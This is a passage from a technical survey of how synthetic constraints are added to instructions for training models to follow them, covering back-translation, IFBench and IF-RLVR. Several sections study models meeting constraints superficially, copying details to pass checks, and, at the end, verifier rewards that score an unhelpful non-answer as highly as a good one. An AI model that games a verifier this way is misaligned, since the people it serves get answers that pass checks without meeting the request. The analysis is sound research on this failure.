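The check in step 2 protects the original request from damage, but it doesn't test whether the added constraints serve that request. Guo and colleagues assess the user's intent during the training stage, using a separate judge called IntentCheck.

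### Why counting constraints is a poor measure of difficulty

Measuring a pass rate takes eight responses per instruction per round, and many pipelines use the number of constraints as a cheap substitute. To see why this can mislead, suppose that a model meets constraint *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, and that the constraints don't affect each other. The chance of meeting all *n* is then

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

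If a model meets each of four constraints 98% of the time, and the constraints are independent, it has about a 92% chance (0.98⁴) of meeting all four. It may do worse on a single hard constraint, meeting it only 30% of the time. If two constraints contradict each other, the model has no chance of meeting both, however easy each would be alone.

In the IFDecorator data, Guo and colleagues found that instructions with more constraints tended to have lower pass rates, but many hard instructions had few constraints and many easy instructions had a long list of them.

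Where the constraints apply also matters. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which a model drafts a document from an outline and each constraint applies to one section. It compares these tasks with "flat" ones, which have no outline and apply every constraint to the whole response. The flat tasks had roughly a tenth as many constraints, yet GPT-5.5 averaged 0.71 on them, against 0.96 on the tasks with outlines.

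GPT-5 nano, a much weaker model, showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.71 on the flat tasks and 0.59 on the outlined ones. The two kinds of task are scored slightly differently because the outlined ones also give points for following the outline's structure. Still, by a raw count, the flat tasks would rank as far easier for both models.

### Choosing constraints that suit the request

One way to handle unsuitable constraints is to generate constraints freely and discard many of them. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* draws hard constraints at random from IFEval's 25 types and excludes combinations that can't be satisfied together. A model chooses any required keywords to suit the request, which avoids requiring a word like "shoulder" for a problem about flower prices. For soft constraints, a model writes yes-or-no questions for a judge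 to answer.

After removing responses that fail these tests, the pipeline uses DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, to look for seven further faults. These include contradictory constraints, responses of the wrong length, answers leaked in the instruction, and unsafe content. Less than 10% of the data remained, or 13,000 examples.

The remaining three checks relate more directly to the request. They test for instructions whose main demand has become unclear, responses that invent facts to satisfy a constraint, and responses in a different language from the instruction. The language check is unusual because it enforces something the user expects but hasn't stated.

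None of the seven directly tests whether anyone would want the constraint. One of the paper's generated instructions, for a school coding task, calls for a game of the student's choice and forbids the word "game". A response can describe a game without using the word, so the two requirements don't contradict each other, but the ban doesn't help a student who has to present a game.

In *STAIF*, Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) try to prevent such mismatches. They sorted tasks into seven categories and constraints into five, then used real user data to see which kinds of constraint people attach to which kinds of task. The pipeline may add only the kinds that occur with the task in question. People and a language model then review the constraints together and remove any that are redundant, conflicting or inappropriate. Of the designs compared here, this mapping of constraints to tasks comes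 closest to checking a constraint's purpose. It shows what users tend to ask for, but not why, or whether a particular constraint would help.

The resulting dataset has 31,088 instructions with an average of 7.8 constraints each, about 53% of them hard. In a check of the code for around 1,000 hard constraints, 96.3% of the verifiers were correct. Because an instruction averages about four hard constraints, roughly one instruction in seven would have at least one faulty verifier if errors were spread at random.

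STAIF is also distinctive in how it makes bad responses for preference training. For each instruction, the pipeline writes three altered copies. One omits half of the soft constraints, one omits all of them, and one reverses them, so that "in an encouraging tone" might become "in a discouraging tone". A model answers each copy, and its answers serve as the worse responses to the original instruction.

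Using all three instead of one raised Qwen2.5-7B's strict IFBench score from 34.0% to 38.4% after this stage of training, although each figure comes from a single run. The altered copies leave the request unchanged, so the worse responses should still answer it. The comparison therefore trains the model to detect soft constraints, but gives it little practice at distinguishing responses that answer the request from those that don't.

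*SEIF*, where the constraints evolve with the model, relies on a filter to remove conflicting or invalid instructions. Without the filter, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained only 1.5 points on IFEval instead of 4.7. Its score on CFBench, another test of constraint following, fell from 47% before training to 45%, whereas with the filter it rose to 51%. The filter agreed with human labels on only about 80% of 400 examples.

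This filter checks consistency and validity, but not purpose. Even so, as training went on, simple requirements about sentences and paragraphs became less common, while those about format, role and audience became more common. An audience constraint at least specifies who the response is for.

LIFT's pipeline checks content as well as form. It takes a topic from Wikipedia, builds an outline, and generates constraints for each section. Some constraints are about form, and a program checks most of those. Others state what the section must cover, and a judge model checks them. In the released version, following the outline counts for 10% of the score and everything else for 90%. A well-formatted document with no relevant content should therefore score badly, as long as the judge correctly marks the content constraints as failed. The judge's verdicts matched those of human annotators only moderately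 well, with an F1 score of 0.73 out of 1 (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms).

Attaching constraints to sections also removes an ambiguity, since "section 2.1 in French" is more precise than "a paragraph in French somewhere". But it doesn't give the constraints a purpose. In the example Goldstein and colleagues print, the task is to write a document with English headings about the Ice Hockey World Championships. The history section must cover the event's origins and importance to the sport, which any reader might want. It must also be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times. The German word is *Turnier*, so a model has to insert an English word into German sentences to pass.

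## Can constraints be taken from answers that already exist?

The pipelines described so far write the constraints first and then look for a response that meets them. Developers can also start with a good response, find conditions it already meets, and add those conditions to the instruction. No model then has to write a response that meets a long list of constraints, which even strong models often fail to do.

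Qi, Peng and colleagues (2024) call this method constraint back-translation in *Constraint Back-translation Improves Complex Instruction Following of Large Language Models*. The term comes from machine translation, where developers create training pairs by translating text in the target language back into the source language. This method recovers constraints from a response, not from checking code as AutoIF's back-translation does.

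### From response to constraints

Suppose a dataset pairs the request "Explain vaccination to a ten-year-old" with the 61-word explanation about germs and fighters, and nobody set a word limit. Back-translation might add these constraints:

| Feature of the response | Constraint added to the instruction | Source |
|---|---|---|
| It has 61 words. | Use between 50 and 75 words. | script |
| Its longest sentence has 20 words. | Keep every sentence to 25 words or fewer. | script |
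| "Germ" and "fighters" are prominent. | Include the words "germ" and "fighters". | script |
| It has no question marks. | Do not use question marks. | script |
| It compares the body's defences to fighters. | Use a metaphor for the body's defences. | language model |
| It opens with germs. | Begin by saying what germs are. | language model |

The response stays exactly as it was, but the pair now shows a model how to meet six constraints at once.

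Qi and colleagues used this method to build a dataset called CRAB:

1. They sampled 4,500 instruction-response pairs from four existing datasets, one of them made with Evol-Instruct. They took only responses of more than 300 words, so that each would meet a variety of conditions.
2. Llama3-70B-Instruct read each pair and listed constraints that the response met. Its prompt gave 13 types as examples, which the researchers had drawn up after looking at 200 ShareGPT conversations.
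3. Python scripts produced six further types: response length, words per sentence, sentences per paragraph, characters per word, keywords and forbidden punctuation. For length, the script picked a random range that included the true count.
4. The Llama model checked the response against the constraints again, and the pipeline dropped any that failed, along with near-duplicates.
5. The pipeline usually sampled six to eight constraints per instruction and shuffled them. A quarter of the instructions got a number outside that range, up to 14.

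CRAB has 13,500 instances, with an average of three instances per seed pair and 7.1 constraints per instance. Half of the instances include one to three worked examples in the prompt.

Qi and colleagues reviewed 50 pairs by hand and found few errors, but the example they print has an obvious one. The seed request is for an easy sequence of moves to solve part of a Rubik's Cube. One of the scripted constraints requires every word of the response to have at least 15 characters, but the longest has 11. "At most 15" would have been true, so the template probably had the comparison backwards.

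Another of its constraints limits the sequence to ten moves. The response states a length of ten moves but lists 13, including two that use the letter J, which isn't a move in standard cube notation. Back-translation checks whether a response meets the constraints, so it can turn a mistake in the response into a requirement.

### Training in both directions

With *x*, *c* and *y* again standing for the request, constraints and response, ordinary SFT minimizes

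forward loss = −log *P*(*y* | *x*, *c*)

where *P* is the probability that the model assigns to the response, given the request and constraints. Qi and colleagues added a second objective, in which the model sees the request and the response and has to produce the constraints:

reverse loss = −log *P*(*c* | *x*, *y*)

They hoped that a model would understand constraints better if it had to work out which ones a text meets. The combined loss is

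loss = *α* × forward loss + (1 − *α*) × reverse loss

However, the researchers used only one of the two at a time. They set *α* to 0 for 70% of the training on CRAB and to 1 for the rest, so the model spent more time naming constraints than meeting them. They mixed CRAB with ordinary ShareGPT conversations, on which they used only the forward loss. They then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset.

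Removing reverse training lowered the average IFEval score of a Mistral 7B model from 54.5% to 52.1%. Removing forward training on CRAB lowered it only to 53.9%. These differences are about the size of the sampling error on 541 prompts, so they don't establish that reverse training, in which the model names constraints, helps more than forward training. They raise the possibility that a model can learn a good deal about constraints without imitating constrained responses.

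Qi and colleagues also tried a form of back-translation in which a model generates both the request and the constraints from a response. Training on the resulting data gave 52.7% on IFEval and lower scores on FollowBench. They suggest that generating both at once is harder than finding constraints for an existing request.

### How CRAB compared with Conifer

The main comparison was with Conifer, whose constraints and responses both came from GPT-4. All the models in this table started from Mistral 7B. The IFEval figure is the average of the strict and loose scores, and the FollowBench figure is the share of responses that meet every constraint. The AlpacaEval 2.0 figure is the share of comparisons the model won against a version of GPT-4, adjusted for the judge's preference for longer responses.

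| Training | IFEval (%) | FollowBench (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conifer, SFT | 53.9 | 44.9 | not reported |
| CRAB, SFT | 54.5 | 43.3 | 13.3 |
| Conifer, SFT and DPO | 55.7 | 50.0 | 17.1 |
| CRAB, SFT and DPO | 59.3 | 49.4 | 18.1 |

The CRAB model did better than Conifer's on IFEval, which has many word and format constraints, and slightly worse on FollowBench. Qi and colleagues trace the FollowBench deficit mainly to style constraints, such as writing like Shakespeare, on which CRAB did much worse. This is probably because the seed responses don't vary much in style. Back-translation can only find constraints that some response already meets, and few responses in a general dataset sound like Shakespeare. A pipeline that writes the constraint first can specify any style. CRAB did better on FollowBench's mixed category, which combines several constraint types to resemble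 real requests.

On AlpacaEval, the final CRAB model scored only one point higher than the other model when each was compared with GPT-4. When the judge compared the two models directly, CRAB won 60.6% of the time after the length adjustment, which is evidence that its responses were better.

CRAB's lead on constraints is less secure. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) retested both final models in *VerIF*, a later paper from the same group. CRAB was ahead by four to five points on the loose IFEval scores, but the strict scores were nearly equal, at 47.3% of prompts for CRAB and 48.1% for Conifer. CRAB also does not account for everything the model learned. Mistral 7B scored 25.2% on IFEval before any of this training, and a version trained on ShareGPT alone reached 46.3% in Conifer's experiments.

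### Does writing to constraints make responses worse?

Qi and colleagues suspected that Conifer did worse on AlpacaEval because GPT-4 had written its responses while trying to satisfy a list of constraints. To test this, they compared responses to 100 instructions from IFEval and FollowBench, with and without the constraints. For 50 IFEval prompts, they removed the constraints by hand. FollowBench provides a plain version of each instruction, which they compared with the version with five constraints. They kept only pairs with the same core request.

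Llama3-70B-Instruct answered both versions. GPT-4o then scored each response from 1 to 5 for engagingness, understandability, fluency and coherence. Responses written to follow constraints got full marks significantly less often. In the paper's example, the constrained response lacked detail and contained unfilled placeholders such as "[database name]".

This suggests that constraint-augmented data can be worse written than the unconstrained data it replaces, even when every response passes its verifier. SFT would then train the model to imitate the worse writing.

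But the test doesn't show why CRAB beat Conifer, because the two datasets also differ in their seed requests and in who wrote the responses. None of the four ratings directly measures whether a response answers the request, and some constraints would lower the ratings even if a model followed them perfectly. For example, a ban on commas makes fluent prose harder to write. A person who needs text without commas may accept less fluent prose, but nobody benefits from the ban in synthetic data.

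Back-translation protects the quality of what the model learns from only if the original response stays in the training data. Peng and colleagues used the method to make about 22,000 instructions for reinforcement learning, with an average of 6.2 constraints each, but the model trained on its own responses instead of the originals. In that setting, the original response is still useful as evidence that the constraints are compatible.

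*Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) applies the reverse route during reinforcement learning. When a response fails some of its constraints, the method rewrites the instruction around the ones it met, so the failed attempt counts as a success. If the instruction for the 90-word explanation of vaccination had set an 80-word limit and banned question marks, the rewritten version could keep the ban and drop the limit. The model would then get some credit for a response that would have earned nothing under an all-or-nothing reward.

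### Constraints that describe an answer

If the seed response is good and the checks work, back-translated constraints are compatible with a good answer because the seed response already satisfies them. They also fit together better than randomly drawn constraints because they all come from the same text.

These constraints still describe an answer rather than what someone wanted. A teacher might well ask for short sentences in an explanation for a ten-year-old, but no teacher would require the word "fighters" without having already thought of the metaphor. In the Rubik's Cube example, the constraints require mostly simple sentences, English and no question marks, while the person asking wanted an easy set of moves. Across CRAB, the Llama model produced a constraint on grammatical structure for 99% of instances and one on literary devices for 92%, which can't reflect how often people care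 about either.

The original writer also gave nothing up to meet these constraints, because the writer never saw them. The data therefore contain no examples of someone working out how to fulfill a request when a constraint makes that harder. Qi and colleagues did not test whether this affects how a trained model handles such constraints.

### The copy-and-paste shortcut

Constraints that describe an answer in enough detail reveal it. Sharma and colleagues examine this problem in *UNSPECIFIC*. One of their source articles reports that the Alaska Association of Student Government organized a protest, and the back-translated constraint requires the writer to identify that association as the organizer. A model can satisfy it by repeating the name. With enough constraints like this, the model can rebuild much of the original article by putting them in order and adding transitions. The prompt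 for generating constraints included an instruction to avoid proper nouns, but that was not enough to prevent the copying.

The pipeline takes a source article, finds a similar one that isn't a near-duplicate, and asks a model for constraints that both articles meet. This should exclude details found in only one of them. In the Alaska example, the new constraint requires a description of how student government or community groups helped organize the protests, and the writer has to decide which groups and what they did.

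A general constraint may be so vague that a model meets it without being told to. One of the shared constraints, for example, required only detailed accounts of the middle portion of events. When Sharma and colleagues had a model write news articles from the main task alone, it met 53% of the constraints shared by two articles, compared with 23% of those taken from a single article. The pipeline then hardens the constraints that the model already met, as described earlier. CRAB has no such step, so an instruction can include "respond in English" even when the model would have done so anyway.

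To detect superficial compliance, Sharma and colleagues summarize each article to a quarter of its length and check the constraints again. If a model has met "the story should have a happy ending" by adding a sentence that announces one, the summary will probably omit that sentence. The table shows the results for GPT-5 Mini, which wrote 25 news articles with 39 constraints each.

| Source of the constraints | Met in the article (%) | Met in the summary (%) |
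|---|---|---|
| One article | 89.7 | 48.4 |
| Two articles | 95.1 | 65.7 |
| One article, easy constraints hardened | 77.5 | 35.5 |
| Two articles, easy constraints hardened | 78.2 | 46.5 |

After hardening, constraints from the two sources were about equally difficult, but more of the two-article constraints survived the summary. GPT-5 Mini showed the same pattern in a larger benchmark, where the two-article constraints led by 5.5 points in news, 12.5 in stories and 9.5 in blogs. Asking a model for general constraints from one article did not help, as 47.6% survived before hardening.

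The two-article constraints also seemed more natural than the single-article ones. In the small naturalness study described earlier, annotators slightly preferred the two-article constraints to human-written ones, but preferred human-written constraints to the single-article ones by 59% to 36%.

Fitting 39 constraints into a 125-word summary leaves about three words for each, so low scores on the summary test may partly reflect a lack of space. To check the effect of length, Sharma and colleagues also had models write 125-word articles directly. With hardened constraints from one news article, GPT-5 Mini met 78.8% in a full article, 37.1% in a 125-word article and 29.3% in a summary. Most of its drop from full article to summary therefore came from the lack of space. Llama-3 8B met 31.2%, 21.2% and 6.5%, so length explains less than half of its drop.

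A detail can also be exactly what a person wants. Someone who asks a reporter to name the organizer of a protest is satisfied if the name appears once, even if a summary would leave it out. Across the models tested, only 28% of the satisfied constraints in news survived a summary, compared with 63% in blogs. Sharma and colleagues think this is because news contains more facts. The test seems to measure how central a constraint is to the text, which depends only partly on whether the model followed it superficially.

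Still, the test can show differences that ordinary constraint satisfaction hides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 met 89.6% of the hardened single-article constraints for news, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 met 74.7%. After summarizing, both scored about 16%. But the absolute figure depends heavily on the judge. Sonnet's summaries scored 24.2% with Haiku as the judge and 7.5% with GPT-5 Nano.

Sharma and colleagues argue that rewarding a model for meeting over-specific constraints would encourage it to copy, and that this may explain some of the superficial compliance seen in current models. They built *UNSPECIFIC* as a benchmark and did not train a model on either kind of constraint, so their explanation remains untested.

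## Does this training make models better at following constraints?

Training on added constraints improves constraint satisfaction, at least for constraints that a program can check. Models get better at both the constraint types they were trained on and new types, although they remain less reliable on the new ones. The best controlled evidence comes from Pyatkin and colleagues, who wrote one set of constraints for training and another for testing.

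### Why a high IFEval score was not enough

By mid-2025, many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, some with as few as 2 billion parameters. Many developers trained on IFEval's 25 constraint types, as Nvidia did for Nemotron-4 340B, so a high score could mean that a model was good at following constraints in general, or only at following those 25 types.

Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to tell these apart. Its 58 constraint types fall into seven categories:

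| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Count | Mention at least a given number of different people. |
| Ratio | Keep very common words, such as "the", below a set percentage of the text. |
| Words | Use only words whose length is a prime number. |
| Sentence | Make each sentence longer than the last by a fixed number of words. |
| Format | Nest brackets at least five levels deep. |
| Copy | Copy the words between two given positions in the prompt. |
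| Custom | List the countries of Africa in reverse alphabetical order, one per line. |

The custom items are complete tasks. The other constraints were added to WildChat requests that had been kept out of the public release, so models were unlikely to have trained on those requests. Annotators checked that each constraint suited its request, and the researchers tried to exclude prompts where a model could satisfy the request or the constraint but not both.

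GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B all scored below 50% on this test, though OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did better. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval, meaning they had learned its particular constraints rather than how to follow constraints in general.

The gap between the two scores is weaker evidence of overfitting than it looks, because IFBench is also harder. The researchers deliberately chose difficult constraints, and a person who can easily avoid commas might still struggle to use only words whose lengths are prime numbers. Some of the drop would probably have occurred even if no model had trained on IFEval's constraint types. The training experiments better separate the effect of new constraint types from the effect of harder ones.

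### The IF-RLVR recipe

For training, Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 more constraint types, called IFTrain. Many of them isolate a basic operation, such as repeating the request word for word, using a letter a set number of times, or starting every sentence with the same word. The recipe has five steps:

1. Take a random request from the SFT data of Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.
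2. Append at least one constraint, and at most *n*, from IFTrain and IFEval. The experiments tried values of *n* from one to six.
3. Consult a dictionary of conflicts, so that no prompt combines contradictory constraints.
4. Fill in the variables, such as the number of sentences, from a wider range than the test uses.
5. Sample 16 responses to each prompt, run the verifiers and reward the responses.

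Most experiments used between 60,000 and 100,000 prompts. A typical run of 2,000 steps took about a day on eight GPUs.

For a prompt with *n* constraints, the reward is

reward = *v*₁*m*₁*w*₁ + … + *v*ₙ*m*ₙ*w*ₙ

where *v*ᵢ is the verifier's result for constraint *i*, and the multiplier *m*ᵢ and weight *w*ᵢ allow some constraints to count for more than others. If every multiplier and weight is 1, the reward is simply the number of constraints met. A response that meets four out of five earns 4.

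The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each response's reward with the average for all responses sampled from the same prompt. It then makes above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely.

Comparing each response's reward with the average lets a model learn from prompts it rarely gets right. Suppose a prompt has one constraint and only one of the 16 responses meets it. The average reward is 1/16, or about 0.06, so the successful response is 0.94 above average and each failure is only 0.06 below. Training therefore strongly reinforces the successful response. When a prompt has several constraints, the reward also gives partial credit, so a response that meets three of them ranks above one that meets two, even if no response meets them all.

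### What the model gained

The main experiment started from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model already trained with SFT and DPO. The table shows its scores before and after IF-RLVR, overall and for some of the categories.

| Test and category | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **IFEval, overall** | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| Upper and lower case | 82.9 | 92.0 |
| Format | 94.2 | 99.2 |
| Keywords | 79.3 | 95.4 |
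| Length | 68.6 | 89.3 |
| **IFBench, overall** | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| Count | 45.3 | 53.1 |
| Format | 35.2 | 64.3 |
| Words | 7.0 | 48.1 |
| Sentence | 13.3 | 36.7 |

The 19-point gain on IFBench is far larger than the sampling error, which is about 3 points for 300 prompts. Yoon and colleagues found a similar gain when they applied IF-RLVR to five model configurations with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. The average IFBench score rose from 27.0% to 44.9%. In both studies, the training also made the answers worse in other respects, which the next section covers.

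It is less clear how new the IFBench constraints were to the trained model. One type, which puts a keyword at a set position in a set sentence, has the same wording in IFTrain and IFBench. Others are similar. IFTrain has a constraint to include a palindrome, and IFBench has one to include at least ten. IFTrain also has a constraint to copy the text between two character positions, and IFBench has one to copy the text between two word positions. The gain is real, and Pyatkin and colleagues designed IFTrain to produce it, but it shows that practice transfers to constraints built from similar operations, not that it transfers to every kind of constraint.

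A program checks every answer in IFBench, so the benchmark can't measure whether training transfers to soft constraints. Yoon and colleagues also used three benchmarks that score responses against a rubric, a list of criteria that can include matters of judgement. IF-RLVR came out ahead in only 14 of 45 comparisons on these benchmarks, so the large gains on hard constraints did not carry over reliably.

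### Starting from a pretrained model

Pyatkin and colleagues also tried the recipe on pretrained models that had never been trained as assistants. They used a prompt format that told these models to reason before answering, and allowed responses of up to 10,240 tokens (fragments of text), compared with 2,048 in the standard setup. This table gives scores after IF-RLVR:

| Model family | Started as an assistant: IFEval / IFBench (%) | Started as a pretrained model: IFEval / IFBench (%) |
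|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 92.2 / 44.6 | 88.2 / 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 89.1 / 45.9 | 87.8 / 53.7 |
| OLMo 2 | 74.5 / 44.6 | 70.4 / 46.6 |

The Llama assistant is the Tülu 3 model. In all three families, the pretrained model ended up slightly worse on the familiar constraints and better on the new ones. Pyatkin and colleagues credit the reasoning for the improvement. This is plausible, since a model that can draft and count before it answers doesn't have to get a sentence length right at the first attempt. But the starting point and the reasoning format changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

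### Which features of the data mattered

Models trained on prompts with up to five or six constraints did better on both IFEval and IFBench than models trained on prompts with up to three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two. More constraints per prompt give the model more to practise. They also make perfect responses rarer, which leaves more differences between responses for GRPO to learn from. The experiment doesn't show which of these helped.

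To test the effect of variety, the researchers trained models on all of IFTrain plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 of IFEval's constraint types. IFEval scores were highest with all 25, while IFBench scores depended much less on the number. A model's IFEval score therefore depends partly on how many of the test's constraint types it was trained on. This experiment is better evidence of overfitting than the gap between the two benchmarks, because the difficulty of each test stays the same and only the training types change.

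Models can also overfit to the numbers in a constraint. Models trained on a range of values separate from the test's consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test's range. For a limit on the number of sentences, for example, the separate training range was 20 to 40 and the test range was 1 to 20. Training on a wider range that included the test's values worked at least as well as training on the test's range, and often better. Some of the loss may be because the higher limits were easier to meet, since many answers stay under 30 sentences anyway and give the model little practice at being brief.

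Models need direct training on some kinds of constraint more than others. When the researchers removed one category of constraint at a time from the training data, IFEval scores fell most without length or keyword constraints. Removing constraints on format or on upper and lower case made almost no difference, and the model still scored about 90%. Tülu 3 was already good at format, so removing format constraints had less effect.

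The last variation was a multi-turn version of the task, in which the model answers a request and the user then asks for a rewrite that meets a constraint. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 45.9% on single-turn IFBench after training on single-turn prompts, 34.7% after training on multi-turn prompts, and 54.8% after training on a mixture of the two. The mixture also gave the best multi-turn IFBench score, 72.9%, though this was only about a point above single-turn training. Training on rewrites seems to be useful alongside single-turn training, but not a substitute for it.

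### GRPO and DPO on the same prompts

Pyatkin and colleagues also compared GRPO with DPO. For each prompt, DPO needed a response that met every constraint, but few of the responses they sampled from five existing models did. The best model, Qwen-72B, met every constraint on 26% of the prompts, and the weakest did so on 6%. The models also tended to succeed on the same easy prompts. Of the prompts they got completely right, 54% had one constraint and only 2% had five.

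This left 31,751 prompts, which the researchers used for both methods. The scores are strict ones.

| Starting model | Method | IFEval (%) | IFBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 after SFT | DPO | 76.89 | 25.2 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | GRPO | 85.77 | 28.6 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT and DPO | DPO again | 79.67 | 29.3 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT and DPO | GRPO | 89.65 | 30.6 |

GRPO was clearly better on IFEval, by 9 to 10 points from either starting model. On IFBench, which tests new constraints, it led by 3.4 points from the first starting model and 1.3 from the second. Pyatkin and colleagues describe GRPO as consistently better, and its scores were higher throughout, but with 300 prompts its leads on IFBench could be due to chance.

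GRPO's ability to learn from rarely solved prompts can't explain much of its lead over DPO here, because both methods used prompts that at least one existing model had solved. A more likely reason is that GRPO scores the model's own responses throughout training, while DPO learns from a fixed set of responses by other models. GRPO reached 30.6% on IFBench in this comparison and 44.6% in the main experiment. The restriction to solvable prompts might also help explain that difference, though the two runs may have differed in other ways.

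SFT can also greatly improve performance on familiar constraints. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a later family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, compares different SFT datasets. A model trained on 100,000 reasoning examples scored 35.7% on IFEval. Adding up to 100,000 examples with checkable constraints raised the score to 70.4%. Adding other kinds of data, such as ordinary chats or safety examples, gave scores between 39.6% and 53.4%, so the extra gain came from the constraint data, not simply from having more examples. The comparison didn't include IFBench, so it doesn't show how much of the gain would transfer to unfamiliar constraints.

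### Constraint data in released models

Developers now use this kind of data at several stages of training. In *Olmo 3*, instructions with checkable constraints make up about 16% of the SFT prompts for the reasoning models. The IF-RLVR prompts, with up to five constraints each, make up 29% of the prompts for reinforcement learning. A response gets the full reward if it meets every constraint and zero if it misses any.

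The reinforcement learning stage had by far the largest effect. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 37.0% on IFBench after SFT, 34.4% after DPO and 47.6% after 750 steps of reinforcement learning. The developers later extended the run to 2,300 steps, which raised the score to 68.1%, and it was still rising when they ran out of computing power. The version that answers without first reasoning gained only about 3 points from reinforcement learning, ending at 39.7%. This fits the idea that reasoning helps with unfamiliar constraints, although the two versions also had different training data. Both runs included maths, code and chat, so the gains can't all be attributed to the constraint data.

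Nvidia's models show the same pattern at a larger scale. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports an IFBench score of 62.3% after SFT and 78.4% after a round of RLVR that covered many subjects at once. The developers then trained a separate "teacher" model for instruction following and factual accuracy. Its exercises included strict formats, instructions that change mid-conversation, and staying consistent over long exchanges. Its training also used human preference data, partly to stop it from overfitting to the exercises. The teacher scored 83.0%. The final model learned from this teacher and others through distillation, in which the student writes its own responses and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. It scored 81.7%.

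*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar division of labour at DeepSeek. The company trains an instruction-following expert with SFT and then GRPO, and distils more than ten such experts into one model. This shows that the company takes instruction following seriously as a separate skill, but not whether the expert's training included added constraints.

Other developers describe their data more fully. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), Nvidia began with 56,000 synthetic prompts, each containing one to ten IFEval-style constraints, but kept only 40,000 because the data was so noisy. It added the training data from Pyatkin and colleagues and 60,000 prompts that paired real chat requests with constraints. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses 14,000 synthetic prompts with constraints that Python code can check, such as those on length, structure and keywords. It treats instructions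 that must hold over a whole conversation as a separate problem.

Tsymboi and colleagues used such data because instruction-following and formatting mistakes made up 37.9% of the failures they found in their company's real traffic. Training with GRPO on their 26,000 Russian examples raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on a Russian version of IFEval from 78.7% to 82.7%. Most other abilities changed little. The model's score for calling software tools rose by 1.6 points in Russian and fell by 0.4 in English.

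Combining the constraint reward with other rewards in one training run proved difficult. When Tsymboi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on constraints and tool use together, its Russian IFEval score rose from 73.1% to 80.1%, but its English tool-use score fell from 61.2% to 54.5%. When they added a reward for general chat, tool use recovered, but the IFEval score fell to 68.7%, lower than before training. They therefore trained three separate expert models and merged their weights. DeepSeek and Nvidia also train experts separately but merge them by distillation.

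Recent results suggest that this training can still improve a strong model when experts write the tasks. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), training on constraint tasks raised a score for complex instructions from 59.2% to 66.8%, a gain of 7.6 points (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.7). A score for retaining instructions rose from 74.8% to 81.2%. The improvement on complex instructions was uneven, as the trained model did better on 107 tasks, worse on 61 and the same on 234.

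### IFBench scores in late 2026

The best models have closed much of the gap that Pyatkin and colleagues found. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, an independent ranking, listed Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. The benchmark has around 300 prompts, so these scores are effectively tied. None of the three models comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

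In 2025, a typical leading model scored more than 30 points lower on IFBench than on IFEval. Grok 4.3's gap would be less than 17 points even if it got a perfect score on IFEval. The gap narrowed within a single model during the longer training run in *Olmo 3*. After 750 steps, the model scored 89.0% on IFEval and 47.6% on IFBench, a difference of 41 points. After 2,300 steps, it scored 93.8% and 68.1%, a difference of 26 points.

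Small differences between published scores mean little because some developers report strict scores and others loose ones, and the number of prompts can vary. For example, Stanford AIMS Lab's version of *IFBench* has 294 items, compared with 300 in the original paper.

A bigger problem is that IFBench's constraints may no longer be new to the models. The types have been public since July 2025, and some developers now train on IFTrain, which contains constraints similar to several of them. A score of 83% shows that the best models can meet most of these 58 kinds of constraint. To test how well models handle unfamiliar ones, researchers would need to write a new set and keep it out of training data.

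## Does it lead models to neglect the request itself?

Training on added constraints does lead models to neglect the request when a verifier supplies the whole reward. In several experiments, IF-RLVR made models satisfy more constraints but give shorter, less helpful answers, and their answers to requests with no added constraints also got worse. The training data alone don't seem to have this effect. In a study that used SFT and DPO instead, models trained on instructions with several constraints got better at answering ordinary requests, though the study's design doesn't rule out other explanations.

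### What the reward leaves out

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show what the IF-RLVR reward omits by ignoring the request. Let *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*) be the probability that an ideal assistant gives response *y* to request *x* under constraints *c*. Then

log *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*) = log *p*(*c* | *y*, *x*) + log *p*(*y* | *x*) − log *p*(*c* | *x*)

The first term on the right measures how likely the response is to meet the constraints. The second measures how likely the response is as an answer to the request alone. The last does not depend on *y*, so it can't affect which response is best. A verifier stands in for only the first term.

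If a program can check the constraint, *p*(*c* | *y*, *x*) is 1 for a response that complies and 0 for one that doesn't. The ideal model then gives the same answers a good assistant would give with no constraint, except that those that break the constraint are removed and the rest keep their relative proportions. For "Explain vaccination to a ten-year-old in at most 80 words", that leaves mostly short, clear explanations. The 13-word answer that ends "Ask a doctor" would be very rare, because a good assistant would hardly ever give it, with or without a word limit. The verifier reward, however, gives that answer the same score as the best explanation.

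The tie carries over into training. In the version of GRPO that *Nemotron-Cascade* uses, each response gets an advantage, which sets how strongly training pushes its probability up or down:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight explanations of vaccination and two stay within 80 words. The average reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43.

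| Response | Answers the request? | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61-word explanation | well | 1 | +1.73 |
| 13-word non-explanation | badly | 1 | +1.73 |
| 90-word explanation | well | 0 | −0.58 |
| Five other long explanations | well | 0 | −0.58 each |

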